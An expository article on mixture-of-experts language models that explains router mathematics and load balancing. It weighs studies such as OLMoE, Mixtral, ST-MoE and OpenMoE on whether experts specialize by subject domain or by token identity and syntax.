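# Whether Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Specialize by Domain or by Token

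## How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens

The layers of a mixture-of-experts language model contain many small neural networks, called experts, and the model passes each piece of text through only a few of them. Researchers disagree about whether training makes experts specialize in subjects such as code or medicine, as their name suggests, or in particular words and punctuation marks, or in something between the two.

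The design has spread because it lets a model have more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, without a proportional increase in the computation for each token. *Kimi K3*, the model card for an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Each token uses 104 billion of them, less than 4 percent.

### Tokens, hidden states and layers

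A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It turns every token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state depends almost entirely on token identity, meaning which item of the vocabulary the token is, and higher layers add information from the context.

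Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which reads information from the hidden states of other tokens and writes it into the current one. Because of attention, the token "cell" ends up with one hidden state in a biology textbook and a different one in a report on prisons. The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer, a small network that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, applies to each position "separately and identically". Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer turns the hidden state $x_t$ of token $t$ into a new one, $x'_t$, as follows:

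$$u_t = x_t + \text{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad x'_t = u_t + \text{FFN}(u_t)$$

A mixture-of-experts layer changes only the last term, replacing the single feed-forward network with $N$ networks, called experts, that have the same shape but different weights. Because the feed-forward step processes each token separately, the model can send two neighbouring tokens to different experts without changing how the rest of the layer works.

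### One routing step

A small learned component, the router, selects the experts for each token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the usual procedure. The router holds one vector of weights $w_i$ for each expert and computes a score by multiplying it with the hidden state, number by number, and adding up. A function called the softmax then turns the $N$ scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

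$$s_i = w_i \cdot u, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities (top-$k$ routing). If $T$ is the set of those experts and $E_i(u)$ the output of expert $i$, the layer produces a weighted sum, which it adds to the residual stream:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i \, E_i(u)$$

In a layer with four experts and $k = 2$, the router might give a token the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

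| Expert | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.61 | yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | no |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | no |

The output is $0.61\,E_1(u) + 0.22\,E_2(u)$. Experts 3 and 4 do no computation for this token and do not affect what this layer adds, although expert 3 missed selection by only half a point. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) likewise states that in the standard scheme, unselected experts contribute neither their outputs nor their scores.

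The two weights in the example sum to 0.83. Many models rescale them to sum to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, explain that without rescaling, the few experts that run would produce a small output when the router spreads its probability thinly over many experts. Kimi K3 differs slightly more from the textbook version. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), its router maps a hidden state of 7,168 numbers to 896 scores, converts each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, adds a correction for each expert and takes the top 16. The corrections affect which experts run but not their weights, which come from the uncorrected scores.

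In these variants, the router is nearly always a single linear map. It receives only the token's hidden state, without a label for the document's subject or a record of where the previous token was sent. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, conclude that tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. An expert can therefore specialize in medicine only if the hidden states of medical tokens share something that a weighted sum can detect.

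Gradient descent trains the router and the experts together, and no one assigns subjects to the experts. It adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces prediction error. The layer's output depends on the router's probabilities $p_i$, so the error signal reaches the router through them. When a selected expert's contribution improves a prediction, the update tends to raise that expert's score for similar hidden states.

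Routing happens once per token in each mixture-of-experts layer. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, one of which uses an ordinary feed-forward network, so each token goes through 92 routing decisions. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, lists the same 93 layers for its November successor, K3.1 Pro, with a new attention mechanism in 24 of them. A computer program of 10,000 tokens would involve 920,000 routing decisions in K3 and more than 14 million individual selections of an expert. The fifth expert in one layer has no special connection to the fifth expert in the next. A "code expert" would therefore have to emerge from millions of separate choices rather than be installed by an engineer. The router in some layer would have to repeatedly send brackets, variable names and the English words in comments to the same expert, while sending it little else.

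### Where the expectation of specialists came from

The idea that parts of such a system would divide up the work is older than the transformer. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addressed the problem of interference, in which a single network learns several different subtasks and weight changes that help with one can harm another. The paper proposed using several expert networks and a gating network, the precursor of the router, to assign each training case to one or a few experts. A mistake would then change the weights of those experts but not the other experts.

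Whether the experts really did divide the work turned out to depend on how one measured error. Earlier systems had compared the desired output $d$ with a blend of the expert outputs $o_i$, weighted by the gate's proportions $p_i$:

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\| d - \sum_i p_i o_i \Big\|^2$$

Under this measure each expert has to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, so a change in one alters the task of all the rest. The result is cooperation, with many experts taking part in each case. Jacobs and colleagues had the gate pick a single expert at random, in those same proportions, and measured the expected error:

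$$E_{\text{compete}} = \sum_i p_i \, \| d - o_i \|^2$$

Now every expert must produce the whole answer alone, and the gate shifts responsibility towards whichever expert does better than the weighted average. (The simulations used a logarithmic variant, which speeds up learning for the best-fitting expert early on.)

In this small test, the networks had to tell apart four vowels, spoken by 75 people, from two resonance frequencies of the voice. On these measurements the vowels form two overlapping pairs. At first the gate gave all experts equal weight, and they all moved towards the same compromise. Once an expert began to receive more error from one pair than from the other, it specialized in that pair, even though the pairs were not labeled in training. The mixtures were no more accurate than single networks of comparable size, but they reached the target error in about half as many passes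 through the data.

Specialists did emerge from training in this case, which helps explain why the expectation stuck, but the result transfers to language models less well than the shared vocabulary suggests. A modern layer adds up the weighted outputs of its selected experts, a method Jacobs and colleagues had abandoned because it made experts cooperate. Top-$k$ routing limits how many experts process each token, but when 16 do, as in Kimi K3, none of them has to produce the answer alone. Nowlan and Hinton (1990), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, tested the competing networks on vowel recognition and found that the gating network's input strongly influenced the kind of division that emerged. In a language model, that input is the hidden state, with whatever mix of token identity and context it holds at that depth.

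By the time mixtures of experts reached large language models, their purpose had changed as well. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) used them to increase capacity. They argued that a network's ability to absorb information depends on how many parameters it has, and that a network that uses only some of its parameters on each input can have far more of them for the same computation. They placed a layer of up to thousands of experts inside a recurrent network, the dominant type of language model before the transformer, and the gate selected experts separately at every position in the text. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters, and they reported gains in capacity of more than a thousandfold with only minor losses in efficiency. They noted that the experts tended to specialize by syntax and meaning, but the training objective included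 nothing to make them divide by subject.

Researchers still expected experts to specialize after the purpose of mixture-of-experts models changed. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) use the term "specialisation hypothesis" for the idea that these models work well because different experts handle different parts of the data or different types of computation. They note that earlier studies had trouble finding the clear patterns this hypothesis might lead one to expect, such as one expert for medical text and another for storytelling.

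### Keeping all the experts in use

The vowel simulations used four or eight experts, and two or three of them ended up doing practically all the work. This did no harm, since a few straight lines were enough to separate the vowels. In a large model, however, idle experts are wasted capacity. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts get more training, improve faster, and so attract still more tokens. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) adds that when developers spread the experts over many devices, an overloaded expert creates a bottleneck.

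The common remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training adds to the prediction error. In the form that Fedus and colleagues gave it, for routing to a single expert, it reads:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of the tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ over the same tokens. With perfectly even routing, both equal $1/N$, so the sum $\sum_i f_i P_i$ is also $1/N$, and multiplying it by $N$ gives 1 for any number of experts. If a layer with four experts sent every token to one of them with near certainty, the result would be close to 4. The factor $\alpha$, which Fedus and colleagues set to 0.01, keeps the penalty from outweighing the prediction error. Since $f_i$ comes from counting tokens, gradient descent cannot act on it directly and instead acts on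 $P_i$, where it reduces most strongly the probabilities of the experts that already have the most tokens.

The penalty has no term for what the tokens are about, but the choice of batch used to compute it can affect specialization. *Function Over Form* (2026) distinguishes a local version, which each device computes on its own few sequences, from a global version, which pools token counts across devices. It also describes an alternative without a penalty, in which training adjusts a bias for each expert according to how far the expert's load differs from the average. The corrections in Kimi K3's router are biases of this general kind.

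Two further design choices, shared experts and upcycling, recur in the evidence on specialization. A shared expert processes every token without being selected by the router. Dai and colleagues added shared experts to their design to hold common knowledge that the routed experts would otherwise each have to learn. Upcycling, which Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Sparse Upcycling* to save training costs, starts a mixture-of-experts model from a trained dense model (one with a single feed-forward network per layer). It copies that network into every expert and adds a router with random weights. The experts therefore begin as identical copies, and only further training can make them differ.

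### What depends on the answer

Whether experts specialize matters for interpretability, the effort to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. In a dense model the obvious parts are individual neurons, but they are poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Methods exist for separating these concepts, but Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that applying them to every layer takes a great deal of computation. An expert with one describable job would be a usable unit without such methods, and a layer has at most some hundreds of experts to describe. If the router instead sends an expert unrelated tokens, the boundary around that expert reflects how the model was engineered and explains little about the model's behaviour.

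Expert specialization also affects whether part of a model can be used alone. An application that only writes code still has to keep the whole model in memory, because experts that are inactive for one token may be active for the next. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) observe in *EMO* that in existing models, the tokens of a single task together activate most or all of the experts. If the router used a small, stable group of experts for each subject, a developer could load only that group, or improve it without retraining the whole model.

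## What it means for an expert to specialize, and how it is measured

Researchers use "specialize" for three different claims about an expert. The first is routing preference, meaning the router selects the expert more often for some inputs than for others. The second is distinct computation, meaning the expert processes those inputs differently than other experts would. The third and most demanding is selective need, meaning the model handles those inputs badly without the expert but keeps its other abilities. A developer who hopes to load only a model's "code experts" is assuming selective need. The usual measurements count routing decisions, which can establish only a routing preference.

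### Preference, computation and need

A router can send different kinds of tokens to different experts even when the experts are identical. At the first step of upcycling, for example, the experts are still identical, but a router with random weights may send most of the brackets in a text to one expert and most of the place names to another. Swapping the weights of those two experts would not change the model's output.

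Evidence that an expert performs distinct computation has to come from its output. Herbst and colleagues score experts on both the tokens they receive and the tokens their output makes more likely, and expect a true domain expert to score high on both. They measure the output with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into vocabulary scores as if it came from the model's last layer. In early layers, the vectors do not line up well with the vocabulary, so the researchers rely mainly on routing, which leaves the claim about computation largely untested in those layers.

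Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, study individual neurons rather than whole experts. Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and they score each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight for its expert. For each domain, they take the top 6.25 percent of the neurons in a layer. If domains differed only in routing, the neurons within an expert would rank in the same order for every domain, and two domains' sets would overlap as much as the number of neurons drawn from each expert allowed. In OLMoE, a small open model that several of these studies use, that maximum averages 40 percent. The measured overlap is 24 percent, compared with 74 percent for two samples of the same domain. Domains that share an expert therefore use partly different neurons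 within it. This is good evidence that computation depends on domain, but part of the difference lies inside the experts, where routing counts cannot detect it.

Selective need is tested by ablation, which means switching an expert off and comparing the damage. Switching off a code expert should damage code much more than medicine, and more than switching off an equally busy expert would. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation without these controls. They identified a "standing committee" in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a few experts with high router weights in nearly every domain, and suppressed it in one layer at a time. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the share of correct answers fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent in three representative layers, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3 percent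 to more than 35 percent. The model clearly depends on these experts. But the paper lists as a limitation that it doesn't compare them with randomly chosen or equally busy experts, so the damage might come from disrupting a layer's main traffic in any way.

### Measures that count routing decisions

The most common definitions come from Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, the paper that introduced the model. It has 16 layers of 64 experts, and each token uses eight experts per layer. For an expert $E_i$, a domain $D$ and a token type $x$, they define:

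$$\text{Domain specialization}(E_i, D) = \frac{n^{(k)}_{i,D}}{n_D}, \qquad \text{Vocabulary specialization}(E_i, x) = \frac{n^{(k)}_{i,x}}{n_x}$$

Here $n_D$ is the number of tokens in the domain, and $n^{(k)}_{i,D}$ is the number of those tokens for which expert $i$ is among the top $k$. The vocabulary version applies the same calculation to all occurrences of one token type. Because the router selects $k$ of the $N$ experts in a layer for every token, the values for one domain average $k/N$ across the layer. This is the chance level, the share each expert would get if routing were random.

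Muennighoff and colleagues compared their model with Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. They also repeated the count using only each token's highest-scoring expert.

| Model and count | Chance level | Highest possible multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, top 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 8 |
| OLMoE, top 1 of 64 | 1.56% | 64 |
| Mixtral, top 2 of 8 | 25% | 4 |
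| Mixtral, top 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 8 |

A value of 25 percent is thus twice chance in OLMoE and exactly chance in Mixtral. For this reason, *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialization, divides expert use by $k/N$. This sets chance to 1 for both models, but their maximum values still differ. A Mixtral expert that received every token of a domain would reach only four times chance.

A domain specialization of 0 percent supports a firmer conclusion than one of 100 percent. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that an expert at 0 percent can be removed without affecting that domain, because the router sends it none of the domain's tokens. An expert at 100 percent receives all of the domain's tokens but may still matter little to it, since another expert might do the same work or the router might give this one a small weight each time. The expert might also receive all the tokens from every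 other domain, in which case it would not be specific to this one.

A preference ratio deals with that last possibility. Lasy and colleagues divide the share of an expert's tokens that come from a domain by the domain's share of the whole corpus. By Bayes' rule, this equals the expert's domain specialization divided by its average rate of selection:

$$\frac{p(D \mid E_i)}{p(D)} = \frac{p(E_i \mid D)}{p(E_i)}$$

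An expert in OLMoE that takes 30 percent of the tokens in every domain is at 2.4 times chance, but its preference ratio is 1 in each domain. The ratio also depends on the mix of text, because it cannot exceed $1/p(D)$. A domain that makes up half the corpus therefore has a ratio of at most 2, even if all its tokens go to one expert.

Vocabulary specialization can be misread in a similar way. Suppose a token that makes up one in 10,000 tokens of text always goes to an expert that handles 12.5 percent of all tokens. Its vocabulary specialization for that expert is 100 percent, yet it accounts for only 0.08 percent of the expert's work. Listing an expert's most frequent tokens does not help either, because common function words dominate any sample of text. Herbst and colleagues therefore compare an expert's tokens with the average for its layer, so a score of zero means the expert receives the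 same mixture of tokens as the whole layer. Lasy and colleagues make the corresponding point about domains: an expert that often processes Spanish will still have many other roles, and Spanish will be a small part of its work over a broad range of text.

Some definitions of specialization guarantee that specialists will be found. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) classifies the $K$ experts selected most often for each language in a layer as language-related. This procedure returns $K$ experts for every language even if routing does not depend on language. The paper then checks whether a single language dominates an expert's routing frequency. Only this check can distinguish experts specific to one language from experts selected often in all languages.

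Other measures describe how unevenly a layer uses its experts, which is separate from whether domains use different experts. *DBES* scores how concentrated a single domain's tokens are on particular experts, so a layer that sent every domain to the same few experts would score high. Wang and colleagues' committee study uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 when one has nearly all of it. If a layer always divided its weight equally among the same $k$ of its $N$ experts, the coefficient would be $1 - k/N$, which is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64) and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128). The measured averages are 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. They fit the claim that the same experts recur, at least at the positions in the text where the study read the router. Wang and colleagues also suggest that larger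 pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few, but the falling ratio $k/N$ would by itself produce nearly the same rise in the coefficient.

To compare domains directly, Wang and colleagues rank the experts in each domain by average router weight, keep the top $k$, and compute the Jaccard overlap of two such sets $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two identical sets score 1. Two sets of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78, and two random sets of eight from 64 average about 0.07. OLMoE's average is 0.87, so a typical pair of domains shares seven or all eight of its top experts. The measure ignores experts ranked below the top eight, so one that ranked ninth in chemistry and last in law would not affect it.

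### What token frequencies predict on their own

These counts don't show why the router sends a domain's tokens to a particular expert more often. Differences in vocabulary between domains can alone produce this pattern. Muennighoff and colleagues call their two measures closely linked for this reason, and mention an OLMoE expert that tends to activate on family words such as "brother" and is also among the most active experts for books.

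Suppose that routing depends on token identity and nothing else. A domain's routing profile then follows from how common each token is in it:

$$P(E_i \mid D) = \sum_x P(x \mid D)\, P(E_i \mid x)$$

An expert might receive 80 percent of all symbols, such as brackets and operators, and 10 percent of all words, wherever they occur. If symbols make up 60 percent of the tokens in a body of code and 10 percent of those in a novel, the formula gives the following shares.

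| Text | From symbols | From words | Share of tokens sent to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 52% |
| Novel | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 | 17% |

The router in this example gets no information about topic, and it would send a bracket in the novel to the same expert at the same rate as a bracket in the code. The expert still looks like a code expert, because it receives three times as large a share of the code's tokens as of the novel's. In a layer with OLMoE's proportions, its share of the code is more than four times what chance would give.

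Only the excess over the prediction shows that context matters. If the expert actually received 65 percent of the code, context would have to explain the 13 percentage points above the prediction. But the relevant context might be very local. A router that responded to the previous token, or to whether a word was a noun or a verb in its sentence, would also produce an excess. A researcher would have to rule out these explanations before attributing the excess to subject matter.

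The prediction can also hide an effect of domain. Researchers estimate $P(E_i \mid x)$ from a body of text, and the name of a rare drug may occur only in the medical part of that text. The estimate for that token is then the rate at which the model routes it to expert $i$ in medical text, so any influence of the medical context counts as an effect of token identity. Comparing the same token in different domains avoids the problem, but only for tokens that the domains share. Zhou and colleagues made such a comparison with the few token types that occurred in all their samples, though they measured neurons rather than expert selection.

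Ablation has the same confound. In the example, switching off the expert would disturb 52 percent of the tokens in code and 17 percent of those in the novel, so the model would probably lose more of its ability to write code. That result might be useful to a developer, but it would not show that the expert held the model's knowledge of programming, because switching off an expert that only processed punctuation would do the same damage.

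### How the design of a study changes its answer

Broad domain labels can hide experts that specialize in narrower subjects. Suppose an OLMoE expert handles 90 percent of the tokens in recipes and 12 percent of those in all other web text. If recipes make up 1 percent of web text, the expert handles 12.8 percent of the whole, almost exactly what chance would give. Muennighoff and colleagues found much more even routing for general web text than for specific sources such as scientific papers, and they attribute this to load balancing, but routing for a mixture of many topics would tend to look even anyway. Wang and colleagues merged the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, one of which includes anatomy, virology, nutrition and ageing, so the overlaps they report are weak evidence about experts for any one of those subjects. Narrow labels can exaggerate domain specialization, because narrower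 subjects have more distinctive vocabulary and token frequencies alone can therefore produce a larger preference.

No one has a correct list of domains to use instead. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) considers several possible sources of labels, including languages, genres and the classes of text-classification datasets, and marks the domains in a typical training mix as "unknown". Synthetic data has known categories, but the paper notes that findings from it may not transfer to real language. Domain labels can also reflect format as well as subject. Zhou and colleagues found that the important neurons for multiple-choice questions and free text in the same category, such as medicine, overlapped by 35 percent on average, compared with more than 60 percent for two samples that shared both format and category. A researcher who drew medical text from an exam and legal text from court opinions could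 therefore mistake a difference in format for one in subject.

The layer matters because hidden states change with depth. Lasy and colleagues tested how well token identity alone predicts routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that selects 4 of 32 experts for each token. They built a table of the experts most often selected for each token and used it to predict routing on new text. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that are correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. The score was 0.47 in layer 4, 0.30 in layer 12 and 0.37 in layer 20. If all experts were used equally often, predicting that every token goes to every expert would score about 0.22, so token identity helps only a little in the middle of the model.

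In OLMoE, by contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues found that vocabulary specialization rises with depth, though the models and measures differ. They calculated it both for the token that enters the model and for the one it is about to predict, and later layers followed the predicted token more closely. An expert that handles positions where the next word will be "Monday" is tied to a vocabulary item, but the current token does not determine its selection, because a prediction depends on the whole preceding context.

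F1 also depends on the proportion of positive cases in a test, so a score doesn't show how specialized an expert is without details of the test. Herbst and colleagues asked a language model to recognize an expert's inputs from a written description of the expert, and reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. Lasy and colleagues reran the method on gpt-oss-20b and got 0.38. The earlier test used ten positive and ten negative examples, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. In the later test, 15 percent of the examples were positive, so the same strategy would score 0.26. The later test also had stricter rules for what counted as a match and did not choose its examples from the expert's strongest activations.

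The number of experts affects how narrowly each one can specialize, as well as the chance level. With eight experts in a layer, as in Mixtral, and dozens of subjects in the data, each expert has to handle several subjects even if they are divided cleanly. With 64, as in OLMoE, each expert can handle a narrower range. A comparison of the two models therefore reflects this difference in addition to all their others.

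The sharpest disagreement about OLMoE may come from which tokens each study counted. Muennighoff and colleagues counted every token in a domain and found that many experts were used well above or below chance. Wang and colleagues found that domains share nearly all their leading experts, but by default they read the router only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with the same words, such as "Answer:". If theirs did, the last token would be the same in every domain and its immediate context would be similar, so a high overlap would be unsurprising even if the model's experts divided the rest of the text by subject.

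A supplementary test partly contradicts this explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on ordinary web text in ten languages, which has no common ending, and again found committees of one to four experts in the reported layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But the members often differed from those found with exam questions, and in six of the 14 layers the two committees had no expert in common. A small core of busy experts thus seems to be a real feature of the model, but its members depend on the kind of text.

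## Evidence that experts follow token identity and syntax

The earliest studies of routing in language models found experts for punctuation, articles, proper names and families of related words, but almost none for subject areas. Some researchers concluded that a token goes to the same experts regardless of the surrounding text. Later tests found that the same word can go to different experts in different sentences, which weakens that conclusion more than the observations behind it.

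### Experts for articles, names and punctuation

Shazeer and colleagues printed example contexts for three of the 2,048 experts in a layer of an English-to-French translation model. The layer was in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. For each of the three, they sorted the positions in a batch of training text by the gate's weight for that expert and listed the words around the highest-ranked positions. Expert 381 received words connected with research, such as "researchers", "innovation" and "scientist". Expert 2004 received words for speed and change, including "rapidly", "swiftly", "fastest" and "volatile". Expert 752 received the article "a", in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "have a central".

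Shazeer and colleagues describe expert 752 as the expert for "a" where the article introduces the direct object of a verb phrase about importance or leadership, so token identity alone cannot explain its selection. The layer was so large that occurrences of "a" had to be divided among experts. The model sent each token to 4 of the 2,048 experts and required every expert to take the same number of tokens, about 0.2 percent of a batch. Since "a" makes up roughly 2 percent of English words, one expert had room for only about a tenth of its occurrences, and the context had to determine which ones. The examples cover only three experts, at the positions where their gate values were highest, so they reveal little about what a typical expert received.

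In *ST-MoE*, Zoph and colleagues (2022) similarly inspected a transformer with an encoder and a decoder. Each half had six mixture-of-experts layers, with 32 experts per layer. The model was trained to fill in blanks: the encoder read a text in which special marker tokens replaced the missing passages, and the decoder wrote out those passages, each preceded by its marker.

In every encoder layer, at least one expert specialized in the markers. Others mostly received punctuation, conjunctions and articles, verbs, proper names, or numbers. One received words for colour and position, such as "dark", "upper" and "inner". Zoph and colleagues acknowledge that they selected these cases and that many others showed no clear specialization. They do not report how many cases were clear or unclear, so the examples show that such experts exist but not how common they are.

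The decoder experts showed no comparable pattern. To put a number on the difference, Zoph and colleagues computed the entropy of the routing of the marker tokens, where $p_i$ is the share of markers that go to expert $i$:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{32} p_i \ln p_i$$

An even spread over 32 experts gives an entropy $H$ of about 3.5. The entropy was 2.2 in the first of the six encoder layers and 1.2 in the last, and it was 3.4 in all six decoder layers. These values correspond to an effective number of experts, $e^H$, of about nine in the first encoder layer, three in the last, and 30 throughout the decoder.

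These entropies describe only the markers, which are much more common in the decoder's text than in the encoder's. If markers made up a fifth of the decoder's tokens, they would fill more than six experts, and the load-balancing loss would push the router to spread them out whatever else it had learned. Zoph and colleagues offer the related explanation that training balanced the load over groups of 456 tokens in the decoder and 2,048 in the encoder, and the decoder's groups covered a narrower range of meanings. They also inspected the decoder's other tokens by eye and found no meaningful specialization by grammar or meaning. This lack of specialization may not carry over to the decoder-only models that most later studies examine, because those models mainly learn to predict the next token of ordinary text.

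A multilingual version of the model gives better evidence that grammar matters apart from token identity. In English text, an expert for prepositions could just have learned a handful of vocabulary items. In the multilingual model, one expert received both "for" and its French equivalent "pour", and another received articles and similar small words from several languages. These are different vocabulary items with similar grammatical roles, so the router must have detected something their hidden states had in common. Zoph and colleagues found no experts for individual languages, which they attribute partly to load balancing over a few sequences at a time.

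Researchers have built models that assign each token to an expert by a fixed, arbitrary hash function that ignores meaning and context. These models performed about as well as models with learned routers, which raises the question of how much learned routing contributes. The result suggests that a model can make good use of its extra parameters even when token identity alone determines the route, so good performance is weak evidence that experts specialize by subject. It does not show what a learned router responds to.

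### Little trace of subject in Mixtral

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for domain experts and were surprised to find no obvious ones. They ran Mixtral on parts of The Pile, a large collection of text from sources such as scientific papers, code and books, and counted how often the router selected each of the eight experts in the first, middle and last of the model's 32 layers. The counts were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems gave slightly different counts, which the researchers attribute to its artificial and narrow language.

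Jiang and colleagues coloured each token in some sample passages by the expert that processed it, and saw that the choice of expert followed the form of the text more than its subject. The tokens that make up "self" in Python code, or "Question" in English, often went through the same expert. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. These observations come from a few passages, with no count of how often the pattern holds.

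They did count how often two consecutive tokens share an expert. If the router chose at random, two tokens would have the same first choice 1/8 of the time, or 12.5 percent. The chance that they share at least one of their two experts is higher. The second token's first expert avoids both of the first token's experts with probability 6/8, and its second expert then avoids them with probability 5/7:

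$$1 - \frac{6}{8} \times \frac{5}{7} \approx 46\%$$

The measured rates, across eight parts of The Pile, were as follows.

| Layer | Same first choice | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| Random routing | 12.5% | 46% |
| First | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Middle | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Last | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |

These rates are hard to explain by token identity alone. Consecutive tokens are usually different vocabulary items, so if identity alone determined the route and the experts had equal loads, neighbours would have the same first-choice expert about as often as two tokens drawn at random from the text. This is the case in the first layer. In the middle layer, neighbours have the same first choice about twice as often as random pairs would, which suggests that their hidden states share information from the surrounding text.

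Neither uneven use of the experts nor runs of similar tokens, such as the indentation in code, seems to explain the whole increase. For uneven use to raise the rate to 25 percent, one expert would need to be the first choice for about 46 percent of tokens, but Muennighoff and colleagues found that Mixtral uses its experts almost evenly in every domain. Wikipedia has few runs of similar tokens, yet its middle-layer rate is 23.6 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for code from GitHub.

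So Mixtral's routing seems to depend on context without following broad subjects. Neighbouring tokens might share a phrase, a sentence structure or a narrow topic, and we can't tell from the repetition rates which of these affects routing. Mixtral is also an unusual model to generalize from, since it has only eight experts per layer and was probably upcycled from a dense model. But in 2026, Lasy and colleagues repeated the comparison on a newer model and again found that routing stays close to the corpus proportions across the parts of The Pile.

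### From domains down to single tokens

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) drew the strongest conclusion in favour of token identity. They trained their own model, which selects 2 of 32 experts, and looked for specialization in progressively narrower categories. They examined the third mixture-of-experts layer because they saw no significant differences between layers.

| Category | Text compared | Result |
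|---|---|---|
| Domain | Web pages, books, code, scientific papers and other sources | Nearly even routing, with a slight preference for expert 21 in code and expert 10 in books |
| Programming language | Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python | No significant specialization |
| Natural language | The same material in 12 languages | Fairly clear preferences, such as expert 14 for Japanese and Korean |
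| Task | Conversations from a chatbot test | Clear preferences, especially in mathematics |
| Token identity | All occurrences of tokens such as "ed" and "an" | Each token concentrated on a few experts |

The texts in the natural-language comparison were translations of one another, so their subject cannot explain why tokens from the 12 languages tended to go to different experts. Routing by token identity would by itself produce this pattern, because different languages mostly use different vocabulary items, particularly with this model's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Xue and colleagues explain the mathematics result in the same way, since mathematical conversations contain more special symbols.

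Xue and colleagues found that some tokens went to the same experts regardless of context, a pattern they call "context-independent specialization". The token "ed" can end "preferred" or "led", and "an" can stand before "apple" or form part of "another", but each went overwhelmingly to the same few experts. They also listed the ten tokens that each expert received most. Expert 31's list included "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30's included "have", "has" and "had".

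The lists also suggest why code and mathematics had seemed to share an expert. Expert 21 strongly preferred the equals sign, the word "and" and the line break, which Xue and colleagues report are more common in code and mathematics than in other text. Token frequencies alone could make Expert 21 look like a code expert, as in the earlier example of brackets in code and novels. But Xue and colleagues did not calculate how much of its apparent preference for code and mathematics comes from these frequencies, so context may also contribute.

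The token lists are more mixed than the best examples suggest. They rank tokens by how often an expert receives them, which favours common tokens. Expert 30's top ten tokens include commas and line breaks as well as forms of "have", and "ed" and "ing" appear on the lists of both expert 30 and expert 31. Some overlap is expected when each token goes to two experts, but calling either one "the expert for auxiliary verbs" describes only part of what it receives.

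A more serious problem is that concentration on a few experts does not show that routing is independent of context. Suppose a word always goes to one pair of experts when it is a noun and to a different pair when it is a verb. A plot of all its occurrences would show strong concentration on four of 32 experts, even though the choice between pairs depended entirely on context. The examples "ed" and "an" are also easy cases, because these tokens have much the same grammatical role in most sentences. A word with several unrelated meanings, such as "bank", would be a harder test.

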